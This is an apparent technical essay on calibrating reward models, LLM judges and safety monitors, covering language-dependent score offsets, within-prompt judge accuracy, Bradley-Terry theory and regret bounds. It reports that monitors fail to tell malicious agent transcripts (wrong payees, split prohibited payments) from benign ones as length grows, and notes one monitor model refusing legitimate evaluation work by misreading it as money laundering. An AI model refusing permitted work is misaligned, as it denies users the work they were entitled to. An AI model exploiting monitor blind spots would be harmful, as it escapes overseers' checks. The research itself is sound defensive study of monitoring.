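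Evaluators scored the same content differently depending on its language. The language models' average ratings ranged from 3.20 for Italian to 3.71 for Hindi. Reward models scored English lowest and Greek highest. Languages with less text on the web generally received higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81 for the reward models. Zhou and colleagues found that evaluators also gave higher scores in languages where the text was less predictable to the underlying model. This explains only part of the effect, because scores still varied by language after they controlled for predictability.

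To test the effect of a single threshold, they set one at the median score for each evaluator and type of question, then counted how many responses it accepted in each language. Every response was the worse one in its pair. For the reward models, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates was 43 percentage points on adversarial chat questions, 37 on safety questions, 34 on ordinary chat and 20 on reasoning.

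Their clearest example is the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B on safety questions:

| Language | Pairwise accuracy | Share of worse responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 23% |
| Ukrainian | 87% | 67% |

One of the questions was why free speech leads to hate speech. The better response challenged the premise, and the worse one accepted it. The model ranked the two correctly in both English and Ukrainian, but it scored the worse response −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it. A matched-pair test would count both rankings as correct, but a filter using that threshold would block the worse response only in English.

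The headline figure of pairwise accuracy above 90% is somewhat generous. Averaged over languages, ordinary chat and safety questions, the eight evaluators scored between 80% and 91%. Those scores count ties as correct and exclude the adversarial questions that produced the 43-point gap. The central finding doesn't depend on the headline figure, because acceptance still varied by up to 34 points where pairwise accuracy was above 95%.

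The threshold matters more for anyone applying the result to monitoring. A median threshold accepts half of all responses, whereas a monitor for rare harm might flag one item in a hundred or fewer. Suppose two languages have equal numbers of items and normally distributed scores whose means differ by one standard deviation. With a median threshold, 69% of one language's items and 31% of the other's would score above it, a gap of 38 points. With a threshold that only 1% of all items exceed, the shares would be 1.9% and 0.1%. The gap shrinks to less than two points, but the ratio between the languages grows from about two to about eighteen. A strict monitor is therefore unlikely to show 43-point gaps, but reviewers could still receive nearly all their flags from one language.

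Offsets account for most of the gap that Zhou and colleagues found. When they subtracted each language's average deviation from its scores, the reward models' average gap across the four question types fell from 33 points to 12. Chance may explain some of the remaining gap, since each language had only about 100 responses per type. But some of it is real, because scores also varied more widely in English than in Persian, and some items scored unusually high or low in particular languages. Subtracting an offset is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each language, which requires identifying the language reliably.

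The judges in this study are well behind the best models of late 2026. The newest two, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, still had gaps of 14 to 33 points, so somewhat stronger models did not remove the problem. The problem also occurs outside benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which Perspective API, a deployed toxicity classifier, moderated roughly four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets.

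Language is an unusually easy context to study because translation can hold the content fixed. Switching an agent's task from a database migration to a spelling correction changes other things too. Offsets between agent tasks could be larger or smaller than those between languages, and we can't tell which from this study.

### A judge that looks better overall than within prompts

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) documents the opposite failure, in which a judge agrees fairly well with reference scores overall but compares responses to the same prompt poorly. The main benchmark contains 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt on a scale from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with the reference scores supplied with the data.

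When the judge chose the response it scored highest for each prompt, it achieved only 21% of the possible gain, even though its overall correlation was 0.47, which a developer might reasonably take as a sign that it is useful. On this scale, 0% is no better than choosing at random and 100% means always choosing the best response. The judge picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

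To explain the difference, Landesberg splits every score into the average for its prompt and the response's deviation from that average. The judge and the reference can agree about which prompts get good responses, about which response to a prompt is best, or both. The correlation between deviations, called the within-prompt correlation, was only 0.27. The overall correlation combines the two kinds of agreement, each weighted by its share of the variance:

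r = r_between × √(B_judge × B_ref) + r_within × √(W_judge × W_ref)

B is the share of variance between prompts and W is the share within them. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, leaving 26% and 19% within prompts. The within-prompt term is therefore 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06. The other 0.41 of the overall 0.47 came from agreement about which prompts had better responses on average, which doesn't help choose between responses to the same prompt.

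A similar calculation on mathematics problems supports this explanation. Answers were either right or wrong, and only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems. Agreement between problems therefore inflated the overall correlation less. It was 0.38, closer to the within-problem correlation of 0.30.

Agreement between prompts can still be useful. If some prompts draw bad responses from every model, a judge that scores all of those responses low could help flag bad responses across the whole stream. Landesberg tested selection within a prompt, so the 21% doesn't measure how well the judge would flag. The result does mean that an overall correlation, like a pooled AUROC, can come largely from differences between contexts.

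Easy comparisons can also inflate the overall figure. The dataset included a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, which the main analysis left out. Adding these responses raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at the original task. Where neither the judge nor the reference had a tie, they agreed on 67.6% of pairs of ordinary responses and 98.2% of pairs that included an unhelpful one. The unhelpful responses scored far below the rest on both scales, so they added a lot of variance that the judge and reference shared. A monitor benchmark full of blatant attacks would inflate the figure in the same way.

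The gap between overall and within-prompt correlation was not peculiar to GPT-5. Landesberg ran five other judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

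Every judge had a higher figure overall than within prompts, but the best judge did well on both. Part of the weakness in the main benchmark came from the scoring format. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave tied scores to two-thirds of pairs. Many of those ties disappeared when it compared responses directly in a separate test.

### When long transcripts confuse a monitor

A monitor might also give a benign transcript a high score because it can't distinguish harmful transcripts from benign ones, rather than because of an offset. In that case, adjusting the threshold for each context won't help.

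Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, report that monitors reading very long transcripts score benign ones as more suspicious than malicious ones. Their transcripts come from a task in which an agent reads a user's emails to find out how much she owes her friends, and then pays them. The researchers added four kinds of violation:

- paying an email address that differs by one letter from the right one
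- paying the wrong person for a role named in the request
- splitting a prohibited large payment into several small ones
- spending from a budget that the user had ruled out

They then padded the transcripts with irrelevant email and file searches, and the longest ran to more than 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Each malicious transcript had a benign twin, identical except for the violation. Monitors scored each transcript from 1 to 5, and the main measure was the "suspicion gap", the average malicious score minus the average benign score.

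With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap between the twins' scores narrowed as transcripts grew and was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. According to the abstract, benign transcripts scored higher than malicious ones beyond 30,000 tokens, but in the results section the gap only shrinks to almost nothing. An offset alone would produce neither pattern. If long transcripts just looked more suspicious in general, both twins' scores would rise by the same amount and the gap would stay the same. A gap of zero suggests that the monitor can no longer tell the twins apart.

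Because the scale stops at 5, the gap between the twins would shrink if length pushed both scores close to the top, even though the original cause was an offset. The result for the monitor would be much the same, since no threshold can separate two transcripts that both score 5. But a longer scale might be enough to fix this.

Yang and colleagues chose the suspicion gap partly because they wanted to penalise paranoia, meaning high scores for benign transcripts. But the gap penalises these scores only if malicious scores don't rise too. A monitor that added two points to every long transcript would keep the same gap, yet it would send reviewers many false alarms if short and long transcripts shared a threshold. The gap has the same limitation as matched-pair accuracy, so a large gap at every length would not have shown that one threshold was safe.

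Their proposed remedy also suggests that the monitors were losing track of the evidence. One model reads the whole transcript and extracts the relevant facts into a short ledger, such as the recipient the user named and the recipient the agent paid. A second model scores only the ledger. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap on transcripts above 50,000 tokens rose to more than 1.5 for most kinds of violation. The transcript therefore contained the information needed to tell the twins apart, and a model could find it when instructed to extract the relevant facts.

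That last condition favours the ledger, because its extraction instructions were different for each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor was only asked to look for suspicious behaviour. People deploying a monitor would not know in advance which kind to check for. The padding was also artificial, and there were only 20 transcripts for each combination of length and position of the violation. Claude Haiku 4.5 also refused to evaluate any split-payment transcript shorter than 40,000 tokens, apparently because it misclassified the request as one for help with money laundering.

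## What does a reward model's score mean on its own?

A reward model's score usually means very little on its own. Developers train most reward models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, and these pairs only determine how far apart the two scores should be. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt but not for another would fit the training data equally well. The data therefore give no basis for using a single threshold across prompts, although the trained network's scores may happen to allow one. This kind of training also does not rule out offsets between contexts, like those Zhou and colleagues measured between languages.

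### How preferences become scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for rating players by the results of their matches. Here each response is a player, and an annotator's preference decides the match. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions behind this. Every response y to a prompt x has a true value r(x, y). Annotators perceive that value with some personal bias ε and pick the response that looks better to them, so an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ when

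r(x, y₁) + ε₁ > r(x, y₂) + ε₂

If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1.2 gives 77%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The normal cumulative distribution function, Φ, would replace σ if the biases were normally distributed. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same sigmoid formula by treating the difference in quality between two responses as random.

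In training, a neural network supplies the scores. For each pair, with y₊ the response that the annotator preferred and y₋ the other one, the loss is

Loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

The loss is 0.26 if the network scores the preferred response 1.2 higher than the other response, and 1.46 if it scores it 1.2 lower. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

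Bradley-Terry scores can't reproduce every pattern of preferences. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), they can do so exactly if and only if the log odds add up consistently around every cycle of comparisons. For example, if A leads B by 1 in log odds and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2. The paper also points out that scores can fit preferences perfectly without reflecting quality. Annotators who don't read closely may favour concise answers or familiar formats, and the scores can reproduce that habit exactly.

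### One free constant for every prompt

Suppose we add a quantity b(x) to every score, where b can be any function of the prompt. For two responses to the same prompt, the predicted preference becomes

σ([r(x, y₁) + b(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + b(x)]) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The shift cancels, so each pair's loss stays the same. The invented scores below show how the shift affects a threshold. The second set subtracts 10 from both poems' scores.

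| Prompt | Response | First set of scores | Second set of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | Good | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fix a bug | Bad | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Write a poem | Good | 1.5 | −8.5 |
| Write a poem | Bad | 0.3 | −9.7 |

Both sets of scores predict that 77% of annotators will prefer the good response to each prompt, so they have the same loss. With the first set, a threshold of 1 accepts both good responses and blocks both bad ones. With the second set, any threshold low enough to accept the good poem also accepts the bad bug fix. More data of the same kind would not help choose between them.

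*Poolwise* (2026), which evaluates reward models on selecting responses across prompts, used real scores to check that a per-prompt offset cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared. Subtracting one offset from all the scores for a prompt did not change the order of its responses for any of the 378 prompts.

The Bradley-Terry model works better for rating chatbots, because the comparisons link all of them. Sun and colleagues report that 130 language models in Chatbot Arena took part in 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 each on average. A chain of opponents links any two chatbots, so the ratings have only one free constant, and fixing one chatbot's rating fixes all the others. In reward-model data, a typical response takes part in a single comparison, so N responses have only N/2 comparisons. No comparisons link responses to different prompts, so each prompt has its own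 free constant.

### What the network fixes by default

A reward model computes all scores with the same weights rather than storing a separate score for each response. It therefore can't set every prompt's offset, b(x), independently, and in practice it always produces some particular b(x). The question is whether that b(x) means anything.

A simple linear model shows why a reward model's score may not measure quality on its own. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features that depend on the response, plus a weighted sum of features that depend only on the prompt, such as its language or topic. The prompt features are identical for both responses in a pair, so they cancel in the difference between the two scores, and the loss has no gradient with respect to their weights. Those weights therefore don't reflect how good the responses are. They stay at their random starting values, or shrink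 towards zero if the developer penalises large weights.

A deep network mixes prompt and response features, so training it to order pairs also changes each prompt's offset. But if two prompts are nearly the same, a smooth network gives their responses similar scores, which keeps their offsets close. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions and with enough data, a network's score differences converge to the true ones. They describe this as recovering the reward up to an additive constant. However, the proof only bounds the error on pairs drawn the same way as the training pairs. If the two responses in each training pair share a prompt, I don't think the proof establishes that the constant is the same for every prompt.

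Some of these offsets are visible in existing models. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gave a reward model identical responses under prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. Responses written for prompts with a white person scored 0.331 higher under those prompts than under the versions with a black person. Responses written for the prompts with a black person also scored higher under the white version, by 0.153. So the white version raised scores by about 0.24 on average, and pairing a response with the prompt it was written for raised its score by about 0.09.

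The 0.24 is an offset that cancels when we compare two responses to one prompt. The 0.09 remains, and the paper warns that training on it could teach a model to tailor its answers to the user's race. Someone who applies a threshold to single responses has to account for both. A developer can look for such offsets by scoring one generic reply under every prompt, as *Poolwise* does.

Scores from different reward models are even harder to compare, because their scales differ. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) measured the average score gap between stereotyped and other sentences about occupations. One model's gap was 27 and another's was 0.002. The paper attributes this to scale rather than to a ten-thousandfold difference in bias. A threshold tuned for one reward model therefore can't be reused for another.

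### Two kinds of calibration

Researchers often report that a reward model is "calibrated", but the word covers two different properties.

Calibration on preferences means that, among pairs where the model predicts an 80% chance that the first response wins, the first wins 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. *RewardUQ* (2026) counts each pair in both orders. If the better response always came first, the first would win every time, and even a perfectly calibrated model would look underconfident.

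The second is the calibration of standalone scores, which the ten transcripts illustrated. *SWE-RM* (2025) explains that if a reward model for software agents is calibrated, 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 should succeed.

A reward model can be well calibrated on pairs and not at all calibrated on individual responses. Both sets of scores in the earlier table give the same preference probabilities, so they are equally well calibrated on pairs. But if someone applied the sigmoid to the second set and read the result as the chance that a response is acceptable, they would get 88% for the good bug fix and 0.02% for the good poem.

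Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, measured preference calibration on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs at three levels of difficulty. They took the score margin between the two responses in each pair from the middle level and fitted a sigmoid to turn it into a confidence:

Confidence = σ(a × margin + c)

They fitted a and c on half of the data and tested on the other half. The calibration error was 2.76% for their own model, WildReward, and 8.81% for ArmoRM, an older reward model. Because the test pairs came from the same benchmark as the pairs used in the fit, the 2.76% shows that score margins can be converted into probabilities for similar pairs, but it is little evidence about what the raw scores mean.

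WildReward was more accurate on pairs where its margin was larger. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions were right on 77% and 78% of these pairs, and accuracy rose to 87% when the margin was above 0.2, which was the case for about half of them. Giving every pair the same confidence could also produce a low error, but it wouldn't show which judgments were more likely to be right.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, in which one of four responses is correct. They calculated the probability of choosing each response with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options by dividing each option's utility by the total utility of all the options. They then compared these probabilities with how often the responses were correct. Models with lower calibration error tended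 to have higher accuracy on the benchmark. The correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for questions about safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well in the latter two because a small slip can make a response completely wrong.

This test still measures the calibration of a choice. A Bradley-Terry score is the logarithm of a utility, so adding b(x) to all four scores multiplies all four utilities by the same factor, which cancels in the division. A reward model could therefore have zero calibration error on this test and still have arbitrary offsets between prompts.

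Peng and colleagues also ran a test in which offsets do matter. They collected 948 single responses from real conversations, each labeled by whether the user's next message showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and measured AUROC over the whole set. WildReward did clearly better than the reward models trained on preference pairs. But on RewardBench, its 8-billion-parameter version got only 86% of pairs right, a lower score than seven of the eight conventional models in the comparison.

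The WildReward paper attributes the model's advantage to its training. WildReward learns from 186,000 single responses, each labelled on a four-step scale from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and its score is the average label it predicts. A score of 3 therefore means the same level of satisfaction for any prompt.

The comparison somewhat favours WildReward, because its training labels and the test labels came from the same kind of conversations and nearly the same automatic labelling process. The other models had never learned to predict users' reactions. Some prompts may also annoy or please users whatever the response, and a model that has learned this will score better on this test. The result is still good evidence that a model can do well on pairs without ordering responses consistently across prompts.

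| Test | What the model has to do | Would adding b(x) change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, RM-Bench | State its confidence in a choice between two responses | No |
| Thies and colleagues, RewardBench 2 | Give each of four responses a probability of being the best | No |
| Peng and colleagues, 948 single responses | Rank responses to different prompts | Yes |

The last test measures order alone, so none of the three establishes that a standalone score is a calibrated probability.

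### Comparing responses to different prompts

One way to tie the offsets together is to ask annotators about pairs that don't share a prompt. The predicted preference is then

σ(r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂) + b(x₁) − b(x₂))

and the shift cancels only if b is the same for both prompts. Suppose annotators compare the good poem with the bad bug fix. The first set of scores in the earlier table predicts that 67% will prefer the poem, and the second predicts fewer than one in 10,000. A handful of answers would rule out the second set.

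If comparisons link every prompt to every other, directly or through a chain, only one free constant remains, as in Chatbot Arena. For 1,000 prompts, 999 well-chosen links would be enough in principle, though noisy answers require many more in practice. Because of the remaining constant, the scores have no natural zero, so someone would still have to find the threshold from labelled examples, but the same threshold could then serve all prompts.

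Sun and colleagues argued that the theory does not require the two responses to share a prompt. They cite an earlier method, RPO, that compared responses to similar prompts as well as identical ones. Their main argument was that comparing across prompts makes labels more accurate, because annotators make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in value, and responses to different prompts differ more on average. In one of their examples, with normally distributed values, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If values vary as much between prompts as within them, the variance of the difference doubles for pairs from different prompts, and by their figures accuracy rises to 72.5%.

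Researchers tested cross-prompt comparisons, which pair responses to different prompts, using six language models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each reward model learned from 40,000 comparisons and then picked the best of 500 responses to new prompts. Those trained on cross-prompt comparisons picked better responses. The gain was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst.

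These experiments don't show that the offsets became meaningful. Picking the best of 500 responses to one prompt depends only on how those responses rank against each other, so the test couldn't detect a change in offsets. The annotators were also existing reward models with added noise, which can compare a poem with a bug fix by comparing their scores. But if those models were trained on same-prompt pairs, part of the difference between the scores is arbitrary, and the new reward model would learn to reproduce it.

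*Reviving The Classics* (2025) concludes that people can compare responses to different prompts if their judgments rest on a single scale of value that covers all prompts. Such a scale is plausible for two prompts that differ by one unimportant word, but much less obvious for a poem and a bug fix, and the paper accepts that what makes a response good may change abruptly from one prompt to another. I would trust comparisons between closely related tasks, but I would expect two people comparing a poem with a bug fix to disagree about what they are being asked.

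### Letting annotators reject every response

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give the scores a zero point by letting annotators reject all the responses instead of choosing one. This is called the "outside option", a term from economics, where models of consumer choice include the option of buying nothing.

The model extends Bradley-Terry. Each response has a value plus random noise, and so does rejection, whose value is a threshold C(x) that depends on the prompt. A factual question may call for a stricter standard than a request for a story, for example. The annotator takes whichever option comes out highest. The noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has the convenient property that the difference between two such terms is logistic. Now let R(x, y) be the value of a response minus C(x), so that rejection always scores zero. With J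 responses, the choice probabilities are

P(choose response i) = e^(R(x, yᵢ)) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(R(x, yⱼ)))

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ e^(R(x, yⱼ)))

where the sum runs over all J responses, and the 1 is e⁰, the term for rejection. The table works this out for two responses.

| Option | Score R | e^R | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 1.2 | 3.32 | 67.4% |
| Second response | −0.5 | 0.61 | 12.3% |
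| Reject both | 0 | 1.00 | 20.3% |

Adding 10 to both responses' scores would leave the preference between them unchanged, but the predicted rate of rejection would fall from 20.3% to about one in 86,000. That lower rate would not fit a dataset in which annotators reject a fifth of such pairs. The scores therefore can't be shifted by an arbitrary constant, either for one prompt or for all of them.

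A score now gives a probability of acceptance on its own. If an annotator sees only the first response, the probability of accepting it is e^1.2 / (1 + e^1.2), or σ(1.2), which is 0.77. In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, 0.77 would be the probability of the response being preferred to one that scored 1.2 lower, and a score of 1.2 alone would not correspond to any probability. Rho and Lee treat a response as acceptable if its score is above zero, meaning annotators would accept it more often than not. Someone who wanted 90% of annotators to accept a response could set the threshold at 2.2.

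Developers have to keep the rejections in their natural proportion. Throwing away half of them to balance the dataset would raise every score by log 2 (about 0.69) and push some unacceptable responses above zero. Some datasets no longer contain this information. Rho and Lee note that annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could mark both responses as invalid, but its creators used the label only to remove those examples.

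### What the 70% reduction shows

Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews. They trained a small language model, with 270 million parameters, to write positive reviews, then gave it the openings of negative reviews and had it write two continuations of each. A sentiment classifier rated each continuation from −1 to 1, and a rating above zero counted as acceptable. To simulate an annotator's choice, they added noise to the two ratings and to a zero that represented rejecting both, then recorded which of the three was highest. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

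They then used the reward model for best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score. A false acceptance occurs when the returned response scores above zero but the classifier rates it below zero. False acceptances rose from 104 with one response per prompt to 210 with 32. More responses mean more chances for a bad one to get a high score by mistake.

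To counter this, they raised the threshold as the number of responses grew. Let F(t) be the share of responses to difficult prompts that score t or less. All N responses score below t with probability F(t)^N, so they chose the threshold τ for which

F(τ)^N = F(0)

Raising the threshold as the number of responses grows keeps the chance that a difficult prompt passes the check the same for N responses as for one. The system generated 16 responses and stopped if the best score exceeded the threshold of 0.599. Otherwise it generated 16 more, and if the best of all 32 didn't exceed the higher threshold of 0.748, it could return nothing.

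| Method | False acceptances | Share of unacceptable responses accepted | Share of acceptable responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold 0 | 210 | 54.1% | 95.4% |
| Two rounds of 16, threshold 0 | 225 | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| Two rounds of 16, raised thresholds | 63 | 15.8% | 65.7% |

False acceptances fell from 210 to 63, the 70% reduction that Rho and Lee report. But the second row shows that the zero didn't bring this about. With a threshold of zero, the system accepted more than half of the unacceptable responses that it had selected. The improvement came from the higher thresholds, and it was expensive: the system turned down 884 responses, of which 548 were acceptable. (The counts for each method add up to 2,000, although Rho and Lee describe a test on 1,000 prompts.)

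The experiment also lacks the most important comparison, which is with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and a tuned threshold. All three methods tested use the reward model with the outside option. The ordinary model might have done as well, because every prompt was the opening of a film review and the offsets between prompts may have been small. A better test would use human annotators and mix tasks as different as poems and bug fixes. In this experiment, the same classifier supplied both the simulated preferences and the correct answers, and the simulated annotators' noise followed exactly the distribution that the reward model assumes.

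Real annotators may not follow that distribution. Since the noise is independent for each response, the model predicts that people become less likely to reject every response as the list grows, even if none of them is good. An annotator shown one response with a score of −1 would accept it 27% of the time, while an annotator shown ten such responses would accept one of them 79% of the time. That is hard to believe if the ten are near copies with the same flaw. Rho and Lee acknowledge the independence assumption and consider it tolerable for their setting.

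### When relative scores are enough

Many uses of reward models don't require scores to have a fixed zero. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, and that any increasing transformation of the true reward does this equally well. Best-of-N selection, for example, returns the same response whatever the value of b(x).

The argument extends to training. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model earns the reward model's score minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

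π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the original model's probability and β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding b(x) to the scores multiplies this by the same factor for every response to x, and the factor disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. The best policy is therefore the same with or without the shift. Offsets may still make training less stable on the way there, which is one reason why Peng and colleagues want scores that are comparable across prompts.

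Sun and colleagues go further and question whether the Bradley-Terry loss is needed. They split up the pairs and trained an ordinary classifier to predict whether each response had won its comparison, from that response alone. With realistic rates of labelling error, the classifier usually selected better responses than Bradley-Terry did. Bradley-Terry did better only when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong.

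The classifier's output can be read as a standalone probability, the chance that a response beats a rival. But if all comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, half of the responses win even when all of them are harmful.

The case for relative scores is convincing when the system has to return one of the responses, but it fails when the system can return none of them, just as a monitor can flag nothing.

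## Can a good ranking be converted into calibrated flags?

Developers can convert a good ranking into flags and probabilities if they have labelled examples from the stream that the monitor will read. They need the labels to set the threshold and the scale of the scores, which comparisons don't determine. The ranking must also be good over pooled pairs. When harm is rare, the known mathematical guarantees are too weak to show that the conversion will work.

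### What a good ranking guarantees

Narasimhan and Agarwal (2013), in *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability Estimation*, worked out how success at ranking, flagging and estimating probabilities are related. They measure success by regret, which is a model's error minus the lowest error that any model could achieve on the same stream. Each task has its own kind of error:

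- Ranking error is 1 − AUROC, the share of pooled pairs in the wrong order.
- Classification error is the average cost of the flagging decisions, where a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, for some c between 0 and 1.
- Probability error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, which is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a benign one.

Someone who has accurate probabilities needs no further data. If an item has probability q of being harmful, flagging it costs c(1 − q) on average and passing it costs (1 − c)q. Flagging is cheaper when q is above c, so c itself is the right threshold. Sorting the items by probability also gives the best possible ranking. Earlier theorems that Narasimhan and Agarwal cite make this precise for probabilities that are only approximately right. With p for prevalence,

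Classification regret ≤ √(probability regret)

Ranking regret ≤ √(probability regret) / (p(1 − p))

A ranking doesn't convert so directly. Its scores might run from −40 to −3, and their order doesn't reveal which score corresponds to a probability of c. Someone has to find the threshold from the distribution of scores and labels. For the best such threshold, Narasimhan and Agarwal prove that

Classification regret ≤ √(2p(1 − p) × ranking regret)

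They also prove a bound for the best increasing function that turns scores into probabilities:

Probability regret ≤ √(8p(1 − p) × ranking regret)

Both bounds shrink to zero as the ranking approaches the best possible one. Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012) had already proved the limiting case in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*: if scores are calibrated and rank items as well as any model could, they are the true probabilities. The threshold bound holds for every c, so a developer who doesn't yet know how to weigh false positives against false negatives can train for ranking first and choose the threshold later.

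These theorems use pooled pairs, as does Agarwal's *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2018), and accuracy on matched pairs can be much higher. In the earlier model of context offsets, a monitor with large offsets ordered 98% of matched pairs correctly but only 58% of pooled pairs. The theorems therefore apply to its 42% error on pooled pairs, not its 2% error on matched pairs.

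### The guarantee when harm is rare

Suppose a monitor has a ranking regret of 0.01, so its AUROC is one percentage point below the best achievable. The threshold bound limits how far the monitor can fall short of the best possible one. If half of all items are harmful, the bound is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01), or about 0.071. Never flagging anything would give a loss of 0.25 if misses and false alarms are weighted equally, so the bound is low enough to be useful.

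If one item in 1,000 is harmful, the bound falls to about 0.0045. But never flagging anything has an error of at most 0.001, since only one item in 1,000 can be missed, so a policy that ignores the monitor easily satisfies the guarantee. The calibration bound has the same weakness. It is about 0.0089, while giving every item a probability of 0.001 has a squared error of only 0.001.

We can work out how good the ranking would have to be. Never flagging costs (1 − c)p and flagging everything costs c(1 − p). Whatever the value of c, the cheaper of these costs no more than p(1 − p). The threshold bound can improve on that only if

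Ranking regret < p(1 − p) / 2

At a prevalence of one half, a ranking regret below 0.125 is enough. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, it has to be below 0.0005, which means the AUROC has to be within 0.05 percentage points of the best achievable.

A loose bound doesn't prove that the conversion fails. For example, two monitors could each have an AUROC of 0.99 on a stream where a perfect ordering is possible, giving both a ranking regret of 0.01. As before, one item in 1,000 is harmful, and a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm.

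- The scores of one monitor follow normal distributions with equal spreads. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate it catches 58% of the harm, and flagging costs about half as much as never flagging.
- The other monitor is the one from earlier that catches no harm until the false-alarm rate reaches 1%, and then all of it. Its best threshold costs almost exactly as much as never flagging.

The theorem gives both monitors the same guarantee, so a developer has to measure detection at the intended threshold to tell them apart.

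The bounds so far assume that the developer knows the whole distribution. In practice, the developer picks the threshold with the lowest loss on n labelled examples, and Narasimhan and Agarwal add a term for the resulting error. With 10,000 labels and 95% confidence, this term alone is 0.29, which is more than the loss from never flagging in the half-harmful stream. The extra terms for calibration stay above 1, the largest possible squared error, until n passes 200,000. The theorems show that the conversion works with enough data, but they don't help a developer decide how much to collect.

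Their experiments suggest that far less data can be enough. They trained a ranking model on a third of a data set of emails, some of them spam, and then discarded that third. They used part of the second third to set a threshold or fit probabilities, and tested on the rest. With few labels, reusing the ranking model worked better than training a new classifier on the same labels. With plenty of labels, training from scratch worked better, because mistakes in the original ranking limited how well any mapping from it could perform. The pattern was the same on a data set of internet adverts. Spam and adverts are common in these data sets, though, so the results are weak evidence about harm that occurs once in 1,000 items.

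### Isotonic regression and Platt scaling

Isotonic regression finds the function that has the smallest squared error on the labelled examples, out of all functions that never decrease as the score rises. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, sorts the items from lowest to highest score and starts with each item's label, 1 or 0, as its estimated probability. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, it merges the two items, or the groups they belong to, and gives every item in the merged group the average of their labels. It repeats this until the estimates never decrease.

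| Item | Score | Harmful? | Start | After one merge | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | Yes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.4 | No | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.6 | No | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.7 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.9 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Items 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so both get their average value, 0.5. That is still higher than item 4's value, so all three get their average, 1/3. A new item whose score falls between those of two examples gets a value between theirs. For instance, a score of 0.65 gets a value of 0.67.

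Every new item that scores 0.7 or more gets a probability of 1, based on two examples. Menon and colleagues warn that if the highest-scoring example happens to be harmful, isotonic regression treats everything above it as certainly harmful. This is the worst place for a monitor to overfit, because reviewers start with the highest scores.

Platt scaling assumes a particular shape instead:

P(harmful) = σ(a × score + b)

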